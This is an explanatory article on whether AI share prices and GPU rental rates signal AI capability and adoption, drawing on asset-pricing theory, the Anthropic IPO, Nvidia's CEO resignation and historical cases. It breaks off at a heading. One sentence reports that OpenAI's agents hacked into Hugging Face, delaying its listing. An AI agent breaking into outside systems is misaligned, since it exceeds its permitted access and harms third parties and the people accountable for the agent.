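# AI company share prices and GPU rental rates as indicators of AI capability and adoption

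## What are AI share prices and GPU rental rates, and what could they signal?

An AI share price is the price of one share in a company whose profits depend heavily on artificial intelligence. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip on which developers train and run most AI models, and a GPU rental rate is the price of using one for an hour, in dollars per GPU-hour. Both prices change from day to day, and people with money at stake set them. Investors, journalists and forecasters therefore use them as evidence of how good AI systems are becoming and how much people use them, which are both hard to observe directly.

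A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. In the standard account its price, P, equals the payments that investors expect in each future year, marked down for delay and risk:

P = E[D₁]/(1 + r) + E[D₂]/(1 + r)² + E[D₃]/(1 + r)³ + …

Here E[Dₜ] is the expected payment per share in year t, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which investors mark down future money, including compensation for risk. If a share will pay $1 next year, investors expect the payment to grow by 5% a year forever, and r is 9%, the formula gives a price of $25. About 69% of that comes from payments more than ten years away. Distant payments make up an even larger share of a young company's price. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant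 Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its adjusted operating income for the first half of the year was $1.6 billion, or roughly $3.2 billion a year. The valuation was about 470 times that yearly figure, so buyers must have been paying for profits the company had not yet made.

Chip time can't be stored. An owner can't recover the income lost when a chip sits idle this afternoon, and a developer who needs a thousand chips this week can't use chips that will arrive next year. The on-demand rate, which involves no long commitment, is therefore roughly the price at which current demand for chip time matches the supply from chips now running. A contract rate, often fixed for one year, reflects expectations somewhat further ahead, because neither side will sign at a rate far from what it expects to pay or earn by renting hour by hour. Those expectations still cover only months, whereas a share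 price reflects expectations over decades.

GPU rental rates and chipmakers' share prices are linked through expected rents. Buyers who plan to rent out a chip will pay more for it if they expect it to earn more over its working life, so expected rents affect what chipmakers can charge, and therefore their profits and share prices. Chip shares can fall even while current rents are high if investors expect new supply or weaker demand to bring rents down later.

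### The companies, and which of them have a share price

| Kind of company | What it sells | Examples | On a stock exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | Yes |
| Hyperscaler | General cloud computing, including AI chips by the hour | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Yes (Google through its parent, Alphabet) |
| Neocloud | Mainly the rental of AI chips | CoreWeave, Nebius | These two, yes |
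| Frontier lab | Use of the most capable AI models, which it trains itself | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Anthropic directly; Google DeepMind inside Alphabet and xAI inside SpaceX; OpenAI no |
| Software firm exposed to AI | Programs that AI may improve or replace | Salesforce, Adobe | Yes |

Good news about AI may not benefit every group of companies. An AI system that can do the work of business software might raise a lab's expected profits and cut those of the firm that sells the software. Investors also choose between groups. WGCU reported that Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital was an early investor in Anthropic, said in November 2026 that the firm had trimmed its holdings in chips and data centres while asking for $5 billion of Anthropic stock.

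Frontier labs are the companies closest to AI capability, and for most of the AI boom they were the hardest to observe. OpenAI still has no share price. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier in 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman postponed the listing after the company's agents hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source software platform. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the new date.

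SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and listed in June 2026 at $135 a share. It is now also a neocloud. Its AI segment, which rents out capacity in the company's Colossus data centres, brought in $7.6 billion of its $14.6 billion of third-quarter revenue, according to *SpaceX Aktie fällt unter den Ausgabepreis* (2026), an article on a German investor site. The share price is a poor gauge of any one of these businesses. When it fell by about 5% on 4 December 2026, only one of the three reasons the article offers concerned AI, a discouraging report about OpenAI's revenue. The other two were doubts about a merger with Tesla and the coming end of the period in which early shareholders may not sell.

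That day also showed how news about an unlisted lab such as OpenAI can partly show up in the share prices of its listed investors and suppliers. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, fell markedly after the report, and the South Korean market dropped too, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. An observer can use such shares as a stand-in for OpenAI, but their prices also reflect everything else those companies do.

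### What stands in for a share price before a listing

The usual substitute is the valuation from a funding round. A company sells new shares to a few investors at a negotiated price, and the valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. The figure is usually months old. It can also overstate the company's value, because investors in a round often receive protections that ordinary shares lack, such as a right to get their money back first. The date of a valuation can also be unclear. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September 2026, then reduced this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when investors showed less interest than it had hoped. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article of 4 December carried by Hindustan Times, treats the lower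 figure as the valuation of the latest financing. dpa-AFX described the round on the same day as still under way, so it is safer to read $1.25 trillion as a target.

In a secondary sale, employees or early investors sell existing shares, and the company receives none of the money. These sales can take place between funding rounds, so their prices can be more recent than the last round's. But the company often decides who may sell and when, the volumes are small, and the parties don't have to publish the price.

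The newest substitute is the pre-listing perpetual future, a contract that lets traders bet on a share's price before the share trades. It has no expiry date and gives its holder no ownership or voting rights. Regular payments between the two sides usually keep the price of a perpetual future close to that of the underlying asset. Before a listing, there is no share price to follow, so the contract's price depends largely on traders' guesses about the first day of trading.

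The market for pre-listing contracts has a short, mixed record. According to the Swiss financial site cash.ch's *Anthropic*, SpaceX contracts traded at about $176 on the morning of the listing, some 17% above the $150 opening price, while contracts on the chip company Cerebras came within 3%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Perpetual Futures On Hyperliquid Signals 25% Pop Above $83 IPO Price* reported that the Anthropic contract stood at $103.67 shortly before trading began. That was about 7% below the opening price and 7% above the close. Three cases are too few to establish a bias in either direction. The market is also small and mostly offshore. Open Anthropic contracts totaled about $422 million two days before a listing that raised $81 billion, according to cash.ch.

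### Capability, adoption and their yardsticks

Capability is what the best AI systems can do in tests, whether or not anyone pays for it. Adoption is how much people use AI and pay for it. The two often rise together, but in 2022–23 each rose without the other. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, so capability rose seven months before customers could see it. In November 2022, the company released ChatGPT, which ran on a model related to ones developers could already pay to use. It differed mostly in how it was presented and in being free, yet more than a million people signed up within a week.

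It is hard to predict how quickly adoption will follow. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told WGCU that radios went from about 10% to 90% of American homes within a decade, while washing machines took several decades. Share prices necessarily reflect investors' guesses about which of these AI will resemble, which laboratory tests cannot predict.

For capability, a convenient yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model. The difficulty is that developers run different models on different tests, and that old tests become too easy. The index gets round this with a statistical model in which a system's result depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty:

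expected result of model m on benchmark b = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))

Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, αᵦ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Fitting all the results at once puts models on a common scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so scores can be compared by their differences but not their ratios. Models that developers keep private have no public score.

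The most quoted measure of adoption is the run rate, or annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If a company's monthly revenue rises in equal steps from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, it books $18 billion for the year, but its December run rate is $24 billion. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is more current than the yearly total, but it can more easily make the business look better than it is because it assumes that the latest customers stay. Companies also calculate it differently. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, and by that measure its run rate was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier.

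People familiar with the matter blamed much of that standstill on the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, whereas sales had surged after GPT-6 in September. The revenue figure doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 was hardly better than its predecessor or better in ways that customers would not pay for. Run rates also depend on both price and usage, so if the token price (what users pay for a unit of text that a model reads or writes) halves while usage doubles, the run rate doesn't change.

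Economists call an indicator leading, coincident or lagging depending on whether it changes direction before, at the same time as or after what it tracks. In the wider economy, building permits tend to lead, industrial production moves with output, and the average length of unemployment lags. By the reasoning above, GPU rental rates should move roughly in step with use, and share prices should lead if investors have any foresight.

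Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the target, though. If a lab publishes a strong model in March, its shares rise in April and customers start paying in June, the share price has lagged capability and led adoption. Coming first also doesn't prove foresight, because a high share price may precede progress partly by helping to pay for it. Anthropic's listing and a private placement alongside it raised more than $107 billion, money that a company can spend on computing power.

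### Why expect information in prices at all?

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He held that the facts an economy needs are scattered among individuals as "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and that much of this knowledge could never enter official statistics. For AI chips, these facts might include a late delivery at one data centre, or a start-up whose customers have doubled their usage. Nobody collects these facts, but the people who know them rent more or fewer chips, or change the rates they quote, and this moves the price.

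Hayek uses tin as an example. If a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, the price rises, and thousands of users economize without knowing which happened. Hayek considers it "very significant" that they don't need to know. Forecasters do need to know why GPU rental rates rose, but the rates alone don't show the cause. It could be a surge in AI use or a shortage of chips, which have opposite implications for how much computing is getting done.

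Hayek adds that prices convey information less well as they become more rigid, although other contract terms may then adjust. For example, a provider offering one-year GPU contracts might keep the quoted rate the same but ask for a larger prepayment.

For shares, the corresponding idea is the efficient market, which Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, defined as one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information. If some signal suggests that a company will be worth more, competing traders buy its shares and bid up the price until the signal offers no further profit, as Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains. Fama distinguished three forms of the idea, which differ in what information counts as available, as an Econlib encyclopedia entry describes. Under the weak form, past prices don't help predict returns. Under the semistrong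 form, prices also reflect all public information, which would include a benchmark score published this morning. The strong form adds private information, such as a lab's results from an unreleased model.

The strong form holds only if information and trading cost nothing, as Fama (1991) acknowledged. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) had shown in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices can't reflect all information when gathering it costs money. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any. But prices would then contain no information and research would be very profitable, so neither situation could last.

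Their model makes this precise. A risky asset returns u = θ + ε, where a trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε. A fraction λ of traders pay. The rest look at the price and try to infer θ from it, but the price also depends on the supply of the asset, x, which they cannot see. What they can extract from the price is

w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − E[x])

where a is the traders' aversion to risk and σ² the variance of ε. The second term is noise, and it shrinks as more traders pay for research. Traders go on switching between paying and not paying until both do equally well. At that point, if ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ,

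1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

with n the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, a measure of how much research can reveal. Prices become more informative when research is cheap, when it reveals a lot, or when traders are less afraid of risk. Oddly, more noise in supply makes no difference in the end, because it makes research more profitable and draws in just enough extra researchers to cancel it.

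If a × c is 0.05, the price captures about 89% of what is knowable when research can explain half of the variation in returns (n = 1), and about 47% when it can explain only a sixth (n = 0.2). The model is simplified and no one has fitted these numbers to AI companies, but the second case seems the more natural comparison for a business whose value depends on profits in the 2030s.

Changes in supply that outsiders don't see can also affect share prices. Early holders of SpaceX shares, for example, became free to sell up to about 798 million of them on 8 December 2026. An outsider who sees the price fall around such a date cannot easily tell whether the cause is bad news or extra sellers, just as the price in Hayek's tin example doesn't reveal why it changed. Rental rates avoid part of this difficulty because a company that rents GPUs knows its own workload without paying for research, and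 the price comes to reflect that knowledge when the company rents the chips it needs.

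## Why does a share price not simply follow capability?

A better AI model affects a share price only by changing the expected payments or the discount rate, r, in the present-value formula. It helps to split the payments into the profit of the whole industry and the part of it that one firm captures. Suppose a firm pays out everything it earns and never issues new shares. Then

P = (1/N) × (E[s₁Π₁]/(1 + r) + E[s₂Π₂]/(1 + r)² + E[s₃Π₃]/(1 + r)³ + …)

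where Πₜ is the industry's profit in year t, sₜ is the firm's share of that profit and N is the number of shares. Capability isn't in the formula. It can influence total profit, the firm's share, the years in which the profit arrives and the discount rate, but so can many other things, and a single advance may push them in opposite directions.

Total profit depends on how much of AI's benefit the sellers can keep. If several labs offer similar models and undercut one another, customers get better AI for less money, and profit may not grow. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) points out that a new technology raises productivity permanently but profitability only temporarily, because in the long run the gains tend to go to workers and consumers.

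Suppose better AI raises the present value of an industry's expected profit from 100 to 150, but also makes it easier for rivals to compete, so investors cut their estimate of one firm's share of that profit from 40% to 25%. The firm's value falls from 40 to 37.5, although the industry's has risen by half. To break even, the firm would have had to keep about 27% of the larger total. An investor who owned every firm in the industry would have gained, but investors can't always do this through the stock market because some of the winners may be unlisted.

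A delay in profits can lower a share price even if investors still expect the same eventual profit and the AI model is as good as they thought. At a discount rate of 9%, a payment of 100 due in five years is worth 65 today. If a shortage of electricity or a slow regulator delays the payment by three years, it is worth 50 today.

*Hypothetical example 2: a higher discount rate and no AI news.* The share in the previous section has a first payment of 1 and growth of 5% a year. Its value is 1/(r − 0.05), where r is the discount rate, so it is worth 33.3 at 8% and 25 at 9%. A rise from 8% to 9% therefore cuts its value by a quarter, and inflation or government borrowing alone could cause that rise. A firm with expected growth of only 2% would lose about 14% from the same change. This is one reason why AI shares can fall further than others when interest rates rise.

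The discount rate also depends partly on AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major model releases. The same release might therefore change both the profits investors expect and the rate at which they discount them.

### Doubt about growth can raise a price

A high share price can be a very poor guide to the growth investors expect when they are unsure how fast the company will grow. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives an example with a dividend of $1 and a discount rate of 10%. If investors are certain of 5% growth, the share is worth $20. If they think 4% and 6% equally likely, it is worth $20.83, the average of $16.67 and $25. If they think 1% and 9% equally likely, it is worth $55.56. The expected growth rate is 5% in all three cases, but the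 price rises with uncertainty because fast growth adds more to the value than slow growth takes away.

An observer who saw the price of $55.56 and ignored the uncertainty would conclude that investors expected growth of 8.2%. If evidence then convinced everyone that growth would be exactly 5%, the price would drop by 64%, although the average forecast hadn't changed. Small changes of opinion also have large effects. If the odds of fast growth fall from 50% to 40%, the price falls to $46.67. The example exaggerates the size of these effects because it assumes that growth of 9% can last forever, but their direction doesn't depend on that assumption.

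Pástor and Veronesi developed this idea in two earlier papers. Their 2009 paper covers the next stage, when a technology spreads. In their model, a tiny "new economy" tries out an invention while a large "old economy" carries on as before. Nobody knows how much the invention would raise productivity, so people watch the new firms and revise their estimate. If the estimate passes a threshold, the whole economy switches to the new technology and can't switch back.

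While the new sector is tiny, its failure would hurt only its shareholders, who can protect themselves by owning many other assets. They therefore demand little extra return, and the uncertainty raises the price, as in the dividend example. Once the whole economy seems likely to depend on the technology, a disappointment would hurt wages and most other investments at the same time. Investors cannot diversify that risk away, so they demand a higher return, r.

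The change shows up in the model's formula for the logarithm of a new firm's market value relative to its book value (roughly, the capital invested in it). The part that depends on uncertainty is

½A²σ² if the economy will never adopt the technology, and

½(1 − 2γ)A²σ² if it adopts the technology now.

Here σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the productivity gain, A increases with the time left for the gain to accumulate, and γ is investors' aversion to risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, so the coefficient on A²σ² changes from +0.5 to −3.5, and uncertainty that previously raised the price now lowers it.

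Good news about the technology therefore raises expected profits, but it also brings economy-wide adoption and its risk closer. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, about 2% of which ended in adoption. In those, the new firms' values rose relative to book value, then fell for five years on average. Investors in the model never expect this fall. The pattern appears only in hindsight, when we select the technologies that succeeded. If the theory is right, a slump in AI shares could be a sign that AI is about to be adopted across the economy.

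The evidence for this second stage is mixed at best. Pástor and Veronesi show that the beta of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, its average percentage move for each 1% move in the rest of the market, doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002. The beta of American railroad shares also rose sharply in the 1850s. Both increases fit the idea that a new technology's risk comes to affect the whole market, but they don't prove that this risk caused prices to fall.

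Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran Pástor and Veronesi's model with the original code and found a more basic problem. With the standard settings, prices fall only in the version where the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can shift expectations from no adoption to immediate adoption, which makes the discount rate jump. If the economy can adopt at any time, each piece of good news brings expected adoption only slightly closer. The discount rate then rises slowly, the better profits outweigh it, and the share price rises throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the two versions behaved alike, but they had plotted the ratio of market value to book value. In the flexible version, that ratio falls even as the price rises, because book value grows quickly.

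Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the pattern the theory predicts, in which prices fall while profits are still improving. They didn't find it in the dot-com crash, when the profitability of internet-era firms fell along with their share prices. For companies held by AI-focused funds, profitability and prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, although surveys suggested that AI adoption was well under way. These results don't decisively refute the theory, because nobody can measure the probability of economy-wide adoption precisely and the data stop before the falls of late 2026. But anyone who explains a later slump this way should first show that expected profits kept rising during it.

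The simpler point about uncertain growth still holds despite the criticism. An AI company's share price can be high even if the average growth forecast is modest, as long as there is a small chance of enormous growth. The price may then fall merely because investors learn more about the company's likely growth.

### AI shares as insurance

Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, argues in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) that AI share prices may be high because people buy the shares to protect themselves against AI. In a "singularity", AI would improve suddenly and dramatically, and the typical household would lose much of its income. AI companies would do very well, so their shares would pay out when the household most needed money, much as fire insurance does. Even if the chance of this happening in any year is small, people will pay more for shares that offer that protection.

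In Chen's main calculation, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends grow to only 1.2 times. Under Chen's assumed risk aversion, an extra dollar is also worth about 3.2 times as much to the household once it is poorer (0.75⁻⁴). The table gives the resulting prices as multiples of the yearly dividend.

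| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

The risk of extinction lowers the premium because shares would pay nobody afterwards. The premium also depends on the household being unable to invest in founders' stakes, unlisted labs and companies that don't exist yet. If it could invest in all of these, it could insure itself properly, and most of the premium on listed AI shares would vanish. By this logic, listings such as Anthropic's should shrink the premium a little, but the household still couldn't invest in future companies.

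AI agents wrote everything in the paper after the preface, apart from an appendix. Chen warns that one proposition, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as written, but the share prices don't depend on it. A more serious weakness is that the multiples follow from numbers that Chen chose, and nobody has estimated them from market data. The paper notes that the Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500, a broader US index, since 2015, but concedes that part of the gap comes from faster earnings growth.

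A proper test of whether AI shares act as insurance would look at returns. Insurance costs money on average, so holders of AI shares should earn less over the long run than holders of similar shares without this benefit. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares with more exposure to AI have earned more. This is only weak evidence against Chen because, as the paper notes, investors may simply have revised their views about which firms would profit from AI. Growing fear of a singularity could produce the same result. In Chen's table, AI shares gain 71% when the yearly chance of a singularity rises from 0.5% to 1%, so people who already held them would have earned high returns.

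*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tests whether shares that respond to news about four kinds of AI risk earn a different return. For one of the four, its evidence points to AI policy as a plausible channel. A premium linked to AI risk might therefore reflect regulation more than lost wages.

It is hard to say how much of today's prices the insurance motive explains, and it may be very little. If Chen is right, though, expensive AI shares still suggest that investors take very powerful AI seriously, but not that they expect to be better off because of it.

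### Anthropic's first day and Nvidia's lost chief executive

Share prices can also move too far within hours for a slow reassessment of AI to be the likely cause. Anthropic sold its shares to investors at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. On 19 November 2026, the first day of trading, they opened at $111.50 (about $2.0 trillion) and closed at $97.17 (about $1.8 trillion). The company's value fell by about $260 billion between the opening and the close, but *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (WGCU and Stan, 2026) does not link the fall to any news about what Claude can do.

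The way companies list their shares explains much of the gap between share price and capability. The company and its banks collect orders, choose a single price and decide who gets how many shares. In the week before Anthropic listed, investors had ordered six times the number of shares available, according to Mint. Such figures overstate demand, because investors who expect to get only part of their order tend to ask for more. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, at a price above its target range of $70 to $78. Even so, the roughly 980 million shares sold, including some from the founders, were only about 5% of the company.

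Investors who got fewer shares than they wanted had to buy the rest in the market. Early shareholders usually can't sell for some months after a listing, so most of the possible sellers were people who had just received shares at $83. The most eager buyers and a small pool of sellers set the opening price, so it was a poor estimate of what investors as a whole thought Anthropic was worth. The closing price was only somewhat better.

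Enthusiasm for AI companies may explain the jump at the opening. The general market mood hardly does, since the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows that day. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that week that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply, although he has an interest in saying so because OpenAI has yet to list. Such enthusiasm may not last. SpaceX shares have risen and fallen without matching changes in AI capability. WGCU reports that they went from $135 at their listing in June to more than $200, then fell to about $108, and were back near $135 by November.

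Nvidia's shares had fallen the week before for a reason unrelated to the quality of AI. On 12 November, the company announced that its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive after press reports about his personal relationships, one of which raised national-security concerns. The shares dropped by as much as 14.4% that day, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Close In The Red But Well Off Early Lows* (2026), but closed only 4.3% down. Small investors bought a record $111 million of the stock in the first half hour, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*, but that is far too little to explain the recovery by itself.

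Nvidia's chips were the same as the day before, and the board said it expected customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption. In *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Morningstar analyst Brian Colello said that "AI is still running on Nvidia gear today". He saw the larger risk in Nvidia's relationships with its customers. Investors had reason to worry about s in the formula, Nvidia's share of the industry's profit, and much less reason to change their view of Π, the total profit.

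Gains in the shares of Nvidia's rivals support this reading. AMD rose 5.86% and Broadcom 5.54% on the day, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 12* (2026). The yield on ten-year US government bonds also climbed to about 5%, and the neocloud Nebius lost 16.8% after publishing its results. But higher interest rates should have hurt AMD and Broadcom as well, so rates can't explain the gap between their share-price moves and Nvidia's.

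The fall on the day of the announcement also understates the effect of the affair. Nvidia lost 13% over the week, and more than half of that came before 12 November, as reports accumulated and a resignation became more likely. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns* also reports that the research firm Bernstein halved its price target from $400 to $200. The Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks a group of chip companies, had risen 17.2% over the four sessions before the announcement. Someone who judged AI's prospects that week by Nvidia alone would have concluded that they had worsened, while the wider group of chip shares suggested the opposite.

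## Did share prices anticipate earlier technological changes?

Comparing one company's shares with its rivals', as with Nvidia in November 2026, can sometimes reveal an unpublished technical fact. In the best-known example, from the early 1950s, the economist Armen Alchian wanted to know which metal the new hydrogen bomb used as fuel. He worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, but the engineers wouldn't tell him. He looked up the producers of the likely metals in a government yearbook, asked a broker for their share prices, and found that only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares were climbing. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and the head of RAND made him withdraw it. The bomb that the United States tested on 1 March 1954 did contain lithium.

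### What the lithium prices show

The memo is lost, but Newhard's *The stock market speaks* (2014) reconstructed the study from old newspaper price lists. He compared Lithium Corp. with producers of three other metals that Alchian had considered.

| Company | Metal | Return in March 1954 | Return in all of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corp. | Lithium | +28% | +461% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | +20% | +62% |
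| American Smelting | Thallium | +15% | +61% |
| Beryllium Corp. | Beryllium | −5% | +64% |

Most of these gains came after the test, and the evidence that the shares anticipated it in the months before is weaker. Alchian remembered a rise from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. Newhard found prices of $3.50 at the low in mid-September and $5.125 at the end of December, when the shares were slightly below their price at the start of 1953. They didn't reach $13 until 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test. Alchian's accounts also differ about when he noticed the rise. He may have seen a much smaller rise than he remembered, or looked at the prices later.

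The press had also discussed lithium's possible role before the test. *Popular Science* speculated in 1952 that hydrogen bombs might contain it, and on 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal called lithium the key to a new, simpler bomb. The shares gained 73% between the end of December and the last trading day before the test, and some of that gain may reflect information that newspaper readers already had.

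Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, looked at the period before the Journal's story. He used an event study, a method that compares a share's actual returns with the returns one would expect without the news. The difference is the abnormal return. To judge whether a run of abnormal returns could be luck, researchers add them up over n weeks and divide by the amount of random variation they would expect:

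t = (AR₁ + AR₂ + … + ARₙ)/(σ√n)

Here ARₖ is the abnormal return in week k, and σ is the standard deviation of weekly abnormal returns in an earlier, ordinary period. A value of t above about 2 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With January to July 1953 as the ordinary period, Lithium Corp.'s t passed that value in mid-November and stayed above it until mid-December, apart from a dip at the end of November. The rise since August was a little over 20%.

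This result is fragile. If the ordinary period ends in June instead of July, the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. If Struby also uses prices from after the test to estimate normal returns, the gains are mostly insignificant until the end of March 1954. Following four shares for about five months also creates many chances for one of them to reach significance by luck.

The company also had ordinary good news. On 30 November 1953, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's earnings for the first nine months had risen from 3 to 26 cents a share. Traders who expected those results would have had a reason to buy regardless of what the bomb contained. Alchian probably did notice a real rise, and his conclusion was right, but we can't tell from the prices whether knowledge of the bomb caused it.

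### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger is a stronger case because the time of its explosion is known exactly, 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. In June, a presidential commission concluded that seals in the booster rockets, made by Morton Thiokol, had failed. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) shows that Morton Thiokol's shares had already fallen far more than those of the other main contractors on the day of the accident. They closed down 11.86%, more than six standard deviations from their usual daily return, while Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell lost between 2.1% and 3.3%.

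In the first half hour, prices distinguished Morton Thiokol from the other three companies much less clearly. By 12:06 p.m. the other three had each fallen between 5% and 8.5% from their prices before the explosion. The New York Stock Exchange had halted trading in Morton Thiokol at 11:52 because there were too few buyers for all the sellers. When trading resumed at 12:36, its shares were down 6%, much like the others at their lowest. The halt was therefore the first clue, and the large gap in prices opened only during the afternoon, as the other three recovered and Morton Thiokol kept falling.

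*Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016), a sceptical blog post, suggests that Morton Thiokol's shares may have fallen further because the company depended more on the shuttle. NASA did provide 18.2% of its sales, against 8.5% to 11.9% for the other three companies. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this difference would explain a fall of only about 4.5%, whereas the shares fell 12%. Their calculation assumes that NASA work affected each company's profits roughly in proportion to its share of sales, but the gap is large enough to allow for some error in that assumption.

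They also note that the fall cut the company's market value by about $200 million, close to what the disaster eventually cost it. The match is less impressive than it looks because nearly three-quarters of their cost estimate is forgone profit on a later contract that Morton Thiokol decided not to bid for.

*Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues, 1996) also found that investors identified Morton Thiokol as the company most likely to suffer from the disaster, but within days rather than hours.

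The prices did not predict the accident. NASA had worried about the seals for years, and on the morning of the launch Morton Thiokol engineers recommended postponing it. Yet Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading in the company's shares before the explosion or around earlier launches. They also couldn't identify any informed traders afterwards. Together, everyone who sold between the explosion and the trading halt avoided about $114,000 in losses, so any insiders who traded gained very little.

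### Why these cases worked

Both questions had only a few possible answers, each corresponding to a listed company. The correct answer greatly affected one company's profits, and some people already knew it. These conditions are unusual. Nobody knows how capable AI will be in five years, let alone which companies will profit from it.

Hindsight also makes the two cases look more convincing than they are. With four candidates, a random choice is right a quarter of the time, so a correct pick is at most four times as likely if prices are informative as if they are not. That would be modest evidence even if someone had chosen the case in advance. But the researchers already knew the right answer when they began, and a case in which the wrong company's shares fell would probably not have become famous.

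A fairer test would include every event of a certain kind, whether or not share prices moved in the right direction. Maloney and Mulherin cite earlier research on airline crashes that also found investors good at detecting fault. That makes the Challenger result seem less like a coincidence, but this evidence is still about blame for accidents rather than the progress of a technology.

### Share prices and productivity

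For the economy as a whole, the best-known evidence comes from Beaudry and Portier's *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations* (2006). They compared US share prices with total factor productivity, using quarterly data from 1948 to 2000. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, and economists often use it as a rough measure of technology in use.

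The method first isolates surprise movements in share prices that are unrelated to productivity in the same quarter. It then separately isolates the surprises that account for long-run changes in productivity. The two sets were almost identical, so the surprises that moved share prices were largely the ones that moved productivity later. Consumption, investment and hours worked rose first, and productivity followed after a few years. An earlier version of the paper, Beaudry and Portier (2004), attributes about half of business-cycle fluctuations to these surprises.

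Beaudry and Portier suggest that share prices move before productivity because investors hear about future technology before companies can put it to use. High share prices may also have helped to pay for the later productivity gains. Kurmann and Mertens showed in a 2014 comment that Beaudry and Portier's statistical method has no unique solution in the versions with more than two variables. This casts more doubt on the claimed boom in consumption and work than on the basic finding that share prices move first.

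Even if that finding is right, it concerns the average behaviour of a whole stock market. *The 'News View' Of Economic Fluctuations* (Beaudry and Portier, 2005) has a somewhat narrower focus. It found that unexpected changes in share prices came before productivity gains in the US sectors that drove overall growth, namely durable goods and especially equipment. But a lead of "a few years" is too imprecise to help forecasters much with dates.

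Share prices can also anticipate a technology by falling. The value of the US stock market fell from more than the country's yearly output in 1972 to 45% of it in 1974, and stayed low for about a decade. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic, 1999) argues that prices fell because investors already expected computers to make existing companies' equipment and working methods less valuable. The companies that would benefit were not yet on the stock market, and many didn't exist. Prices recovered in the 1980s and 1990s as new companies listed.

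Their method combines a theoretical model with the history of one stock market, so the sample is in effect a single episode. The main objection is that oil prices quadrupled and inflation surged in 1973–74, which could have pushed shares down even if computers had no effect. It is also hard to believe that investors foresaw the consequences of computing so clearly only a few years after the first microprocessor went on sale. The argument is more useful as a warning that a share index leaves out unlisted companies. If the companies that will profit from AI are unlisted while those it will harm are listed, the index could fall because investors expect AI to succeed.

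### The internet boom

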